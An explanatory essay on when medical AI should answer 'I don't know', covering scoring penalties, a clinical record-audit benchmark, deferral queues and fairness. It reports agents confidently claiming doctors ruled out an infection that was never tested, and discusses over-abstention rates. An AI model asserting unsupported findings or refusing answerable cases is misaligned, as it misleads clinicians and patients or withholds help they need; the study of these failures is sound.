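The case for "I don't know" is strongest where the user can't check the answer. A radiologist can look at the scan again, but a patient at home has only the chatbot's reply, and a fluent wrong diagnosis looks the same as a right one. The objection is that a tool is useless if it keeps abstaining, and Watanabe and colleagues point out that it can also do harm through unnecessary tests and delayed treatment. A developer who aimed only to reduce wrong answers could do so by having the model abstain on everything.

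Plain accuracy has the opposite fault. It gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A model tuned to score well on accuracy alone would learn never to abstain. Machcha and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both report accuracy this way, alongside separate abstention rates.

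A penalty for wrong answers deals with both problems. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer loses *x* points, a model that is right with probability *p* should answer when

*p* − *x*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *x* ÷ (1 + *x*)

With *x* = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with *x* = 9, when it is more than 90% sure. This is Chow's rule applied to exam scoring. Guessing below the threshold no longer raises the expected score. A model that always abstains scores zero, which is less than the expected score of a model whose answers are correct more often than the threshold.

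Whether a model should answer any questions can depend on *x*. On complete MedQA questions, the option to abstain lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 54% to 38%. With *x* = 1, the option still raises its score from about 9 to 14 points per 100 questions. With *x* = 9, its scores with and without the option are both far below zero, and the model should leave every question to someone else.

A penalty for wrong answers still doesn't account for the work that abstaining creates when a doctor has to take over. A benchmark could also subtract points for each abstention, or report coverage alongside selective risk. It should also mix complete questions, incomplete but decidable ones, and undecidable ones, so that a model has to tell them apart to score well. The newest large models in these studies, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, came out in late 2025 or shortly afterwards, and stronger ones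 have appeared since. The stronger models' rates could be quite different, though not necessarily better, given how GPT-5.2 compared with GPT-4o on the undecidable cases.

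## Separating missing data from ambiguous evidence in record audits

A fact is missing from an exam question because somebody left it out, but when a program can't find a test result in a hospital record, either nobody did the test or the program searched in the wrong place. One patient's record can run to thousands of entries over many years, and longer records seem to make it harder to tell which happened. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four language models 1,500 questions about facts that the records didn't state, so the right answer was always "insufficient information". The models gave that answer 88–99% of the time when given only the patient's last visit, but 70–91% when given the full record.

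Hospitals regularly audit their records to find out whether staff followed a protocol or whether a complication occurred. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents (language models that run their own searches and calculations) could do these audits. They wrote 25 audit questions with clinicians and applied each to 30 patients, using real records from one academic medical centre. The agent searches one patient's record, can consult a library of guidelines, and answers Yes, No, "Indeterminate: Lack of Data" or "Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous".

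### Written criteria for a kidney injury

One of the questions is whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. Healthy kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood, so a rising level suggests injury. The agent first needs a baseline. This is the lowest creatinine value from 3 to 12 months before admission, or failing that the value at admission, or failing that an estimate for patients with known chronic kidney disease. Written criteria then define all four answers:

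| Answer | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Yes | A baseline; at least one value in the 48 hours after the scan; a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL or to at least 1.5 times baseline; no chronic dialysis or end-stage kidney disease |
| No | A baseline; at least two values after the scan; no such rise; no chronic dialysis, and no kidney disease of stage 4 or worse |
| Lack of Data | No baseline, fewer than two values after the scan, an unclear scan time, or no scan in the record |
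| Medically Ambiguous | Chronic dialysis or end-stage kidney disease, or earlier values that vary too much to give a baseline |

Suppose a patient's baseline creatinine is 1.0 mg/dL, so 1.3 or more counts as a rise. If the values after the scan are 1.1 and 1.4, the answer is Yes, and if they are 1.1 and 1.2, it is No. If the only value is 1.1, the answer is "Lack of Data", because the level may have peaked later. In a patient on chronic dialysis, a machine removes creatinine, so a rise from 6.0 to 6.8 is weak evidence of how the patient's own kidneys are working, and further measurements would have the same problem.

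Asking for one value for "Yes" but two for "No" makes sense, since a single high value proves a rise and a single normal one can't exclude it. (Two values taken an hour apart would also pass, which seems too lenient.)

Trying the criteria on made-up patients quickly exposes some remaining faults. A patient whose only value after the scan is 1.4 meets the criteria for both "Yes" and "Lack of Data". The answer should be "Yes" by the test that Watanabe and colleagues applied to clinical scores, because no further value could undo the rise. A patient with stage 4 kidney disease, a steady baseline and two unchanged values fits none of the four answers, because "No" excludes stage 4 and the ambiguity criteria cover only end-stage disease, dialysis and unstable baselines.

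A precedence rule can settle which label to use when a patient fits more than one. In the scenario on long-term kidney function, the criteria assign "No" to frail older patients whose creatinine stays flat. These patients could also fit "Medically Ambiguous", because muscle loss lowers creatinine and can hide a real decline in kidney function.

### More data or an expert's judgement

The two indeterminate labels are useful because they call for different next steps. If a patient still in hospital has only one creatinine value after a scan, a nurse can take another blood sample. For the dialysis patient, a kidney specialist would have to judge from other signs whether anything has changed. With a single "indeterminate" label, staff would have to work out which step to take, and they could easily waste a specialist's time on a patient who only needed a blood test.

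The labels don't always match the next steps. "Lack of Data" includes patients who never had a CT scan, for whom no test would help because the question doesn't apply. In the medication list scenario, "Medically Ambiguous" covers a medicine that changed at discharge when the record doesn't show whether the doctor intended the change. A phone call to the doctor might settle that, so the evidence is insufficient rather than ambiguous.

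*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested both next steps on a different task, deciding whether a hospital must report an accident to the state of Minnesota. In 1,362 of its cases, an important fact was missing, and the model could ask for it before answering. In another 257, the facts were complete but the state's policy didn't cover the case or was contradictory, and the model was supposed to answer "Uncertain" so that a person would decide.

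GPT-5 gave the right verdict in 88.7% of the cases with a missing fact but in only 7.8% of those with an unclear policy, 72.4% of which it labelled reportable. The newer GPT-5.5 was right in 91.9% and 66.5% of these cases, respectively. A single abstention score could therefore hide that a model handles missing facts well but often fails to recognise ambiguity.

Even the 88.7% makes GPT-5 look better than it is, because it asked no questions in 26.2% of the cases with a missing fact. If it was right every time it asked, it must still have guessed correctly in more than half of the remaining cases.

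### Over-commitment and over-abstention in 16 systems

Chatrath and colleagues measure the two kinds of abstention error separately:

over-commitment rate = indeterminate cases that got a Yes or No ÷ all indeterminate cases

over-abstention rate = Yes or No cases that got an indeterminate answer ÷ all Yes or No cases

Here "indeterminate cases" means those whose reference answer is one of the two indeterminate labels. The published figures imply that there were 150, 123 for lack of data and 27 for ambiguity, and that the other 600 had a definite answer.

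The team tested 16 systems, each a language model plus the software that lets it use tools. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%, over-commitment from 21.3% to 55.3%, and over-abstention from 7.3% to 16.5%. The table shows six of the systems. Precision is the share of cases given a label for which that label was correct.

| System | Accuracy | Over-commitment | Over-abstention | Precision, "Lack of Data" | Precision, "Medically Ambiguous" |
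|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 38.7% | 7.7% | 62.6% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 32.0% | 10.5% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 21.3% | 11.2% | 56.5% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 39.3% | 16.5% | 45.8% | 32.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 66.5% | 52.7% | 10.5% | 54.3% | 26.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 55.3% | 10.5% | 52.6% | 28.8% |

Chatrath and colleagues conclude that all 16 systems under-abstain, because each has a higher rate of over-commitment than of over-abstention. But the two rates have very different denominators. Claude Opus 5 over-committed on 48 cases and over-abstained on 63, so it used the indeterminate labels 165 times when the reference used them 150 times. Seven of the 16 systems used these labels more often than the reference did. Their main problem was abstaining on the wrong patients, and calling that under-abstaining is a bit misleading.

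All the models had low precision on both labels, at 46–67% for "Lack of Data" and 26–65% for "Medically Ambiguous". If a hospital sent an expert every case that Kimi K2.7 Code labeled "Medically Ambiguous", nearly three-quarters of those cases would not be medically ambiguous.

The systems were much better at distinguishing missing data from ambiguous evidence than at deciding whether the record settled a question. When they abstained on truly indeterminate cases, the number they mislabeled ranged from at most 4 for Claude Opus 5 to at most 13 for Kimi K2.7 Code. But the test had only 27 ambiguous cases, so a dozen errors could still be a large share of them.

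A hospital should not expect any of these figures in daily use, because the team deliberately balanced the sample to include many difficult and indeterminate cases. Precision would change the most. In an ordinary audit, only 5% of cases might be indeterminate, instead of 20%. If GPT-5.5 kept the same two error rates, in 1,000 cases it would correctly abstain on about 31 of the 50 indeterminate ones and wrongly abstain on about 73 of the other 950. Only 30% of its abstentions would be justified, compared with 67% in the benchmark.

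### The infection nobody tested for

One case shows how a system can find the gap in a record and still give a definite answer. The patient had cirrhosis and arrived with hepatic encephalopathy, confusion caused by toxins that a damaged liver no longer removes from the blood. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026), in a shorter account also called *CliniCARE-Bench*, explain that the audit question is whether the record contains a trigger for the episode and whether doctors checked the other likely triggers.

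The record showed several triggers. The patient had stopped taking the medicine that clears the toxins, and had abnormal electrolytes and injured kidneys. The patient also had fluid in the abdomen, and an infection of that fluid is the most dangerous trigger. The test for it is paracentesis, in which a doctor draws a sample with a needle. Nobody did one during the admission and it is too late to do one now, so the reference answer is "Lack of Data".

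Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, 12 of them "Yes", with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven responses stated that doctors had ruled out the infection, although there was no fluid result. The thirteenth system, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered "No" with 88% confidence, although it was the only one credited with flagging the missing test.

Chatrath and colleagues treat that "No" as a failure at the last step, after sound reasoning. But the answer depends on how one reads the question:

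- If the question is whether there was a trigger, the answer is "Yes", whatever the fluid would have shown.
- If it is whether there was a trigger and doctors had checked the others, the answer is "No", because they hadn't.
- If it is whether doctors had established the cause, the record can't settle it.

The reference answer is based on the third reading. The seven systems that labeled an untested infection as ruled out were still wrong, but GPT-5.6 Sol's answer is easier to defend than the benchmark's grading suggests.

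The agents saw the question but not the written criteria, so they partly had to guess what the graders meant. The kidney question, for instance, omits the rule that "No" requires two creatinine values, so an agent that answers "No" after finding one normal value has over-committed under a rule it never saw. When the team gave clearer guidance about ambiguity in an earlier version of the prompts, the systems recognised roughly three times as many ambiguous cases. Overall accuracy stayed flat, perhaps partly because so few cases are ambiguous. Some of the over-commitment therefore comes from the instructions, and a hospital could reduce it by giving the agent its full criteria.

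The three systems that correctly answered "Lack of Data" met none of the clinicians' criteria for a sound investigation of this case, and one of them stated a confidence of 0%. A correct Unknown label is of little use to a reviewer without the reason for it. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), another test of agents that search records, has a stricter scoring rule, under which an abstention counts only if the agent's visible searches show why it couldn't answer.

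Definite answers can be right for bad reasons too. Chatrath and colleagues also counted a verdict as correct only if the agent had taken none of the shortcuts clinicians had prohibited, such as ruling out this infection without a fluid sample. This stricter scoring lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points.

### Where the reference answers came from

For most cases, the right answer came from a majority vote of three AI systems, built on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and not from a clinician. Each system was given the record and the full written criteria. They agreed unanimously on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. Clinicians decided the other 11, on which the systems gave three different answers.

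GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the 16 systems tested, so their scores partly measure agreement with their own votes. The advantage can't have been overwhelming, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came seventh, but even a slight one could explain GPT-5.5's lead of half a percentage point over Claude Opus 5.

Clinicians then checked a sample of 75 cases. The vote had produced a majority in 70 of these, and the clinicians agreed with the reference answer in 64 of the 70 (91%). They agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but only 18 of the 24 split ones. If those rates hold for the whole benchmark, clinicians would reject about 46 of the 750 reference answers. That is tolerable if the mistakes are spread evenly, but if most fall among the 150 indeterminate cases, the over-commitment rates could be quite inaccurate.

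The check was also not fully independent, because the clinicians read the three systems' reports instead of searching the record themselves. They would have missed anything that all three systems missed. Each time they rejected a majority verdict, they sided with the system in the minority. This may mean that one of the three is nearly always right, or just that reviewers tend to pick from the answers they are shown.

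In another check, two clinicians separately reviewed 25 cases and agreed on 20 (80%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69 between the two clinicians. It was 0.87 between one clinician and the reference answer, and 0.81 for the other. Chatrath and colleagues take this as support for the AI-assisted answers. It is some support, but both clinicians had read the same three reports, which probably pulled them towards the majority view. The sample is also small, so the clinicians' true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 60% to 93%.

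The vote might be more valuable as a deferral rule than as an answer key. A hospital could accept unanimous verdicts, which made up 74% of cases, and send the rest to a clinician. Running the same system several times works less well. On a subset of 148 cases, GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict three times out of three for 77% of cases, and about 18% of those consistent verdicts were wrong, compared with 28% of its verdicts overall. Repetition catches unstable mistakes, but many of its mistakes were stable. (The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the voting systems had the written criteria and the clinicians had read their reports.)

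### Defining "ambiguous"

If two clinicians with the same written criteria and evidence disagree on one case in five, anyone who defines "ambiguous" should expect disagreement about that label too. *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, a survey of intensive care specialists, found poor agreement on written cases even among those who were very familiar with the definitions of sepsis and confident in applying them. Each diagnosis required subjective judgements about whether there was an infection, whether an organ was failing, and whether the infection was the cause.

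*CareTransition-Audit* (2026) tested 11 AI models on a 46-question checklist applied to 50 hospital discharge summaries. According to the abstract published by the company Centific, the best model's agreement with clinicians reached a kappa of only about 0.5, and all the models struggled to identify items that clinicians had marked "Unclear".

Chatrath and colleagues use "Medically Ambiguous" when the evidence is available but doesn't support a "unique, clinically defensible interpretation". Taken literally, this definition makes a case ambiguous if one competent reviewer can defend "Yes" and another can defend "No". The benchmark instead settles most disagreements by majority vote, so a case with two votes for "Yes" and one for "No" is labeled "Yes". The systems split on 183 cases, but only 27 of the 750 have "Medically Ambiguous" as their reference answer.

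Some split cases result from mistakes by people or programs rather than from ambiguous evidence. The most common error clinicians found in the AI reports was misapplied criteria. It would be better to have two reviewers judge the case separately and then compare their reasons. If one of them has overlooked a value or misread a rule, the comparison resolves the disagreement. If they still disagree, the case is ambiguous, and the record should include both arguments for the next reviewer.

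Definitions should also use observable facts where possible. In the kidney scenario, a record is ambiguous if the patient is "on chronic dialysis", which is easy to check, or if earlier creatinine values "fluctuate materially", which reviewers can reasonably interpret differently. Suppose a patient's values were 0.9 and 1.3 in the year before admission, and 1.3 both before and after the scan. Because the baseline is the lowest earlier value, 0.9, the patient appears to have a rise of 0.4 and a kidney injury, although creatinine did not change after the scan. A numerical rule would catch this, for example by calling the baseline unstable if the earlier values differ by 0.3 or more, the smallest rise that counts as an injury.

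Precise rules of this kind can produce high agreement. Han and colleagues built all their uncertain cases from 11 specific gaps or contradictions in Minnesota's policy, and two safety experts agreed that all 30 sampled cases were ambiguous. However, the experts reviewed the cases together and checked an intended answer, which is easier than choosing one independently. A list of known gaps also can't cover unforeseen ones, so a hospital could supplement such a list with an open "other" category and assign two reviewers to every case in it.

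## Deferral rates, staffing and who gets deferred in triage

In a record audit, an indeterminate case can wait until next week for an expert, but in triage, where staff decide who needs care first, the patient is in the waiting room while the case waits for review. Whether an Unknown label helps that patient depends on the reviewer and the queue as well as the program.

### Total error after review

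Selective risk covers only the cases a program answers. To count everyone's mistakes, add the reviewers' errors on the rest:

total error = coverage × selective risk + deferral rate × reviewers' error rate on deferred cases

Suppose a program is wrong for 5% of patients when it answers every case. With an Unknown label, it keeps the 80% of cases it is surest about and gets 2% of them wrong. Reviewers take the other fifth and get 15% of those wrong. Total error is then

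0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 15% = 1.6% + 3.0% = 4.6%

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, but the hospital's error rate has only fallen from 5% to 4.6%. That is four fewer mistakes per 1,000 patients, and it took 200 reviews.

The gain is small because the reviewers are barely better than the program on the deferred cases. At full coverage, the program makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 patients. Of these, 16 are among the 800 patients it keeps and 34 are among the 200 it defers, so its error rate on the deferred patients is 17%. Deferral reduces total error only if the reviewers' error rate on those patients is lower.

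| Reviewers' error rate on deferred cases | Total error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 15% | 4.6% |
| 17% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 6.6% |

The formula should use a reviewer's error rate on deferred cases rather than their usual error rate, because deferred cases are harder than average. In the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, volunteers had labelled ordinary photographs with 96.1% accuracy, but a different group, shown only deferred photographs and no message about the AI, was right 58.4% of the time. The researchers had picked the deferred photographs so that the AI was wrong on half. Even without seeing the AI's predictions, this group was less accurate on the photographs it had got wrong (50.5%) than on those it had classified correctly (66.3%).

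### Three deferral rates, from 1.8% to 75%

*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* tests a program that sorts images into three tumour types and "no tumour", and withholds an answer when its confidence is too low or its entropy too high. Its answers for 1,000 images included 34 errors. It withheld 18 of those answers, 12 of them wrong. Almost any reviewer would do better on those 18 images, but the other 22 errors went out with no warning, so even a perfect reviewer could only bring the total error rate down to 2.2%. Catching more errors would take more deferrals, but how many is unknown because the study's records contain only totals, not the score for each image. They also don't show which images were used to set the thresholds, so the result may overstate how well the program works.

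The program in *Selective classification with machine learning uncertainty estimates improves ACS prediction* (Garcia, Kitzmiller and colleagues, 2024) deferred far more often. It used records of ambulance patients with chest pain or similar symptoms to predict acute coronary syndrome (ACS), a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks. The researchers set the cut-off so that the program would answer for 80% of patients, and it answered for 75% of 1,127 later patients. For the patients it answered for, sensitivity was 94% and specificity was 96%, compared with 90% and 86% when it answered for everyone.

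The highest deferral rate comes from a test on endoscopy images, which show the inside of the gut. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a program on 837 images of one size and tested it on 5,909 images of other sizes, as a stand-in for a change of equipment. Accuracy was 68.3% on all the test images and 85.2% when the program deferred on 75% of them and kept only those it was surest about.

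| Study | Deferral rate | Error rate at full coverage | Selective risk | Program's error rate on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 1.8% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 67% |
| Chest pain | 25% | 13% | 5% | 37% |
| Endoscopy | 75% | 31.7% | 14.8% | 37% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the error rate that reviewers have to beat. Specialists could probably beat 37% easily, so deferral looks worthwhile in all three cases. But a clinic that defers 75% of its images saves little work, and the remaining quarter still isn't safe to leave to the classifier.

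The gain in endoscopy came mainly from normal images. Specificity rose from 84.5% on all images to 98.5% on the quarter where the program was most confident, while sensitivity rose from 46.1% to only 61.1%. (The paper also gives 41.7% for sensitivity at full coverage.) The paper's rates imply that this quarter contained about 525 abnormal images, of which the program called about 200 normal. It also called about 940 truly normal images normal, so nearly one in five of its confident "normal" answers was wrong, and no reviewer would have looked at those images. These figures conflict with the conclusion by Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues that abstention "reliably triages confident-normal cases".

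### Workload and queues

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive each day and the program defers 10% of them. If each review takes six minutes, the 100 deferred cases need ten hours of review a day. One reviewer working eight hours a day gets through 80, so the backlog grows by 20 cases a day. After a month it is 600 cases, or seven and a half days of work for that reviewer.

The deferral rate also understates the work, since hard cases take longer. Bondi and colleagues estimated that deferring about 1,000 of a month's 109,000 photographs would take three hours of human time instead of 302. But the 302 hours allow ten seconds for every photograph, and by their own estimate an easy one takes a second. On that basis, reading everything would take about 33 hours, and the deferred 1% of photographs would account for more than 8% of the time. (CoDoC's 66% cut in workload likewise counted readings, not minutes.)

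Waiting times become a problem well before reviewers reach full capacity. Suppose the 1,000 patients arrive at random over 24 hours and one reviewer is always on duty, with reviews that average six minutes but vary a lot. If reviews take up a share *u* of the reviewer's time, the standard formula for the average wait before a review starts is

average wait = 6 minutes × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

| Deferral rate | Share of reviewer's time | Average wait |
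|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 4 minutes |
| 15% | 63% | 10 minutes |
| 20% | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 22% | 92% | 66 minutes |
| 23% | 96% | 138 minutes |
| 25% | 104% | Grows without limit |

In the ambulance study, the deferral rate was supposed to be 20% but turned out to be 25%. The same five-point difference in this example would turn a half-hour wait into a queue that grows by ten patients every day.

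Real arrivals also bunch together, and staff go on breaks. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem for social media posts. Platforms commonly send a post to a human if its harmfulness score falls between two fixed thresholds, which overloads reviewers at busy times and leaves them with too little to do at quiet ones. The paper instead proposes sending a post to review only if the expected harm from relying on the program outweighs the delay that one more post would cause, estimated from the number already waiting.

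Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best policy for a language model backed by a queue of experts. Under Chow's rule, a deferral has a fixed cost. Here the cost includes the waiting it will cause later, so it depends on the backlog. As a simplified example, let a wrong answer cost 20, and let a deferral cost 2 plus 0.5 for every case already in the queue. The system should then defer when the chance of a wrong answer exceeds

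(2 + 0.5 × cases waiting) ÷ 20

That is 10% with an empty queue, 35% with ten cases waiting and 60% with twenty. On medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts always finished before the next question arrived. Once they fell behind, ignoring the queue made the results worse.

Both papers assume that reviewers are always right, which makes deferral look better than it is. A bigger problem for hospitals is that a patient with an unclear heart tracing might see a doctor at three in the afternoon but get the program's guess at nine in the evening, only because the department is busier. Deferring less when reviewers are busy is sensible for social media posts, but in an emergency department, a growing queue seems a better reason to call in another doctor than to rely on the program's guesses.

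### What happens to patients nobody has reviewed

Some deferred patients will still be waiting when the shift ends, or when waiting any longer becomes dangerous. The hospital needs a default for them. Trials comparing the possible defaults seem to be lacking, but the ambulance figures allow a rough comparison. They imply that about 24% of deferred patients had ACS, and that on deferred patients the program's sensitivity was about 82% and its specificity about 53%. Take 40 unreviewed patients, ten of whom have ACS:

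| Default | Ten patients with ACS | Thirty patients without ACS |
|---|---|---|
| Treat as urgent | All seen early | All seen early, ahead of other patients |
| Keep the place in line | Seen after the usual wait | Seen after the usual wait |
| Use the program's answer | About 8 flagged, 2 cleared | About 14 flagged, 16 cleared |
| Send home | All sent home | All sent home |

Sending deferred patients home from triage is indefensible, because they are more likely to be ill than the patients the program classified. It can still happen by accident if the software displays deferred and low-risk patients the same way, as the COMPOSER sepsis alarm did. In routine eye screening, a deferred patient can safely go home as long as someone books a repeat photograph or a referral.

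Treating every deferred patient as urgent is the safest choice for them, but it makes other patients wait longer. In a queue of ten people who each need six minutes, moving the last person to the front saves that person 54 minutes and makes each of the other nine wait six minutes longer, which is also 54 minutes in total. Reordering this queue doesn't change the total wait, but it can shift the waiting to people who are less likely to come to harm.

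Researchers have modeled this trade-off for radiology software that moves suspicious scans up the list. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration, shows that such software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments, which makes sense because moving up a short queue saves little time. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) extends the model to several programs at once and counts the delays to patients with other urgent conditions, which earlier work had mostly neglected. If a quarter of all patients move to the front because the program labels them Unknown, they will delay patients it has classified as ill with high confidence.

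Keeping deferred patients' place in line is probably the best general default, because it leaves them where they would have been without the program. It should have a time limit, so that if nobody has reviewed the case after, say, 20 minutes, the patient moves up and a nurse repeats the basic measurements. Using the program's answer is harder to justify, because the hospital would be acting on answers it had decided not to trust.

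### Unequal effects across patients

Deferral rates differ between groups of patients. The ambulance figures imply that the program deferred about 33% of people with ACS and 23% of those without it, so any delay in review would disproportionately affect people with ACS. In the endoscopy test, the program's uncertainty was much higher for mild ulcerative colitis than for severe inflammation of the oesophagus. Reviewers there would get many subtle cases, on which experts also often disagree.

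Abstention can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* on five datasets, including one of chest X-rays for detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Doctors often drain the fluid through a tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does worst on patients with fluid but no tube or other support device. These patients most need a diagnosis, because doctors may not have found or treated their effusion yet.

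A confidence threshold doesn't catch these mistakes if the program is confident when it makes them. Here is an invented example with 100 effusion patients in each group:

| Cases the program answers | Right and wrong, with tube | Accuracy, with tube | Right and wrong, no tube | Accuracy, no tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 and 10 | 90% | 45 and 55 | 45% |
| All but the least confident | 75 and 5 | 94% | 25 and 35 | 42% |
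| Only the most confident | 45 and 2 | 96% | 10 and 15 | 40% |

Jones and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. When confidence follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution, abstaining improves a group's accuracy if the program is right more than half the time on that group, and worsens it otherwise. In a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell steadily as the program abstained more. On the chest X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. Even when every group gained, the weakest often gained least. In a language task, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

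Fixing the classifier before adding the Unknown label works better. When the researchers trained it to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group, accuracy became more even across groups and abstaining then helped all of them, though small gaps remained on the X-rays. This method requires group labels on the training images, and a hospital may not know in advance that chest tubes matter.

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, studied final decisions instead of the program's answers. They used emergency records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and from MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. For triage, a program predicted which patients would die or need intensive care within 24 hours, and for discharge, it predicted which would return within 30 days. A second program, the "auditor", hid predictions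 that were likely to be wrong or uncertain.

The clinicians' original decisions were real, but their responses to the program were simulated. The simulated clinician accepted a prediction only if it rated the patient as worse off than first thought. The clinician always accepted these predictions for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had many chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted them 20% of the time for everyone else. Each score below is the probability of ranking a patient with the bad outcome above one without it.

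| Task | Clinicians alone | Program alone | All predictions shown | Best result with some hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding predictions prevented most of the damage in discharge decisions, where the clinicians were more accurate than the program, although in Boston they would have done even better without the program. In triage, where the program was more accurate, hiding predictions lost some of the benefit. A hospital should therefore find out whether its clinicians or the program are more accurate at a task before hiding predictions.

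Brown and colleagues measured unfairness by averaging the gaps between groups in sensitivity and in the false alarm rate. If sensitivity is 80% for one group and 70% for another, and the false alarm rates are 10% and 14%, the score is (10 + 4) ÷ 2, or 7 points. They compared patients by race, age and gender. In most comparisons with the realistic program, hiding some predictions was fairer than showing them all. They saw no sign that the auditor deprived some groups of useful predictions.

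This is reassuring but doesn't contradict the X-ray result, because a clinician still decided every case. Some of the differences by age come from the simulation's rule that clinicians always accept warnings about elderly patients.

### How clinicians respond to a deferral message

The total-error formula uses the reviewers' error rate after they learn that the program has deferred, which may differ from their rate without any program. In the experiments described earlier, telling reviewers about a deferral raised accuracy by 3.5 points in the wildlife study but lowered it by 7 points among the clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues. The fall in the clinicians' accuracy was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was.

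Small changes like these matter a lot when deferral has only a small benefit. In the example at the start of this section, reviewers got 15% of deferred cases wrong and total error was 4.6%. If the message lowered their error rate by 3.5 points, as in the wildlife study, total error would be 3.9%. If it raised their error rate by 7 points, as in the clinicians' study, total error would be 6.0%, and the hospital would do better to let the program answer every case. Neither effect will transfer exactly to another task, but the difference between them is large enough to justify measuring the effect locally.

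More medical training didn't seem to protect clinicians from wrong AI scores. The scores lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and replacing the scores with the message recovered 13 of those points. Among physicians, the scores lowered accuracy by 10 points and the message recovered only 2. Jabbour and colleagues treat these subgroup results as exploratory.

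One possible explanation is that the AI deferred on some diseases while still showing scores for others. A clinician who sees "heart failure: likely" and nothing definite about pneumonia may focus on the heart. Participants in the wildlife study had only one question to answer per photograph, so nothing else competed for their attention. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27, versus 1.17 without AI, where 1 is the easiest rating).

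In PRAIM, unlabelled scans carried no explicit message, but in triage a nurse needs to know that a patient is waiting for review. A more specific message, such as "Pneumonia not assessed: X-ray unclear. Please check," might help because it gives a reason and makes it harder to mistake a missing result for a negative one. This wording is untested, so a hospital could try it on alternate weeks before adopting it.

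### Setting and monitoring a deferral target

A clinic can use its staffing to set a maximum deferral rate. If it has 20 hours of reviewer time a day and keeps a fifth of that free for busy spells, 960 minutes remain. With 1,000 patients a day and six minutes per review, it can defer at most 960 ÷ 6,000, or 16%, of cases. Bondi and colleagues similarly chose thresholds that maximised the combined accuracy of human and AI under a cap on the deferral rate. The clinic should choose its thresholds using its own recent cases and reviewers' actual decisions on the kind of case the program defers.

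It also needs a minimum sensitivity for the cases the program keeps. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues recommend choosing coverage to meet such a minimum on images from the clinic where the program will run. If the minimum were 90%, their own program would fall short on the unfamiliar images, even for the quarter of cases it classified with the most confidence. The clinic should then leave the program switched off, however much its average accuracy improves.

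After that, someone has to monitor the deferral rate. With 1,000 patients a day and a target of 16%, the daily number of deferrals will nearly always fall between 125 and 195 if the true rate matches the target, so a count outside that range is worth investigating. Small clinics can't detect changes as quickly. A clinic with 250 patients a week should expect 23 to 57 deferrals, and a rise from 16% to 20% would usually go unnoticed for weeks.

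A classifier needs checking as soon as it is used with a new camera or at a new site. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-lesion classifier mostly on images from dermatoscopes, which are lighted magnifiers, and tested it on smartphone photographs. Its F1 score, averaged over the four diagnoses, fell from 74% to 55%, and its calibration and selective coverage also got worse.

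Deferring the least certain 16% of patients every day keeps the rate on target and protects the reviewers' workload, but it can hide a serious fault. If a scratched lens makes half of all images unclear, the system will still defer only 16% and classify the rest. With a fixed confidence threshold, deferrals would normally rise sharply and somebody would investigate. The fixed threshold is therefore safer for triage, as long as the clinic has a plan for the extra reviews.

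A steady deferral rate doesn't prove that the answers are still good. The clinic normally learns the right answer only for cases that reviewers see. Saketos and colleagues explain that if the system's first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be correct, it treats that level as safe and stops deferring such cases, so no further reviews can correct the mistake. They recommend using a cautious estimate of accuracy. For example, ten right answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 74%, so the system should keep deferring until it has more evidence.

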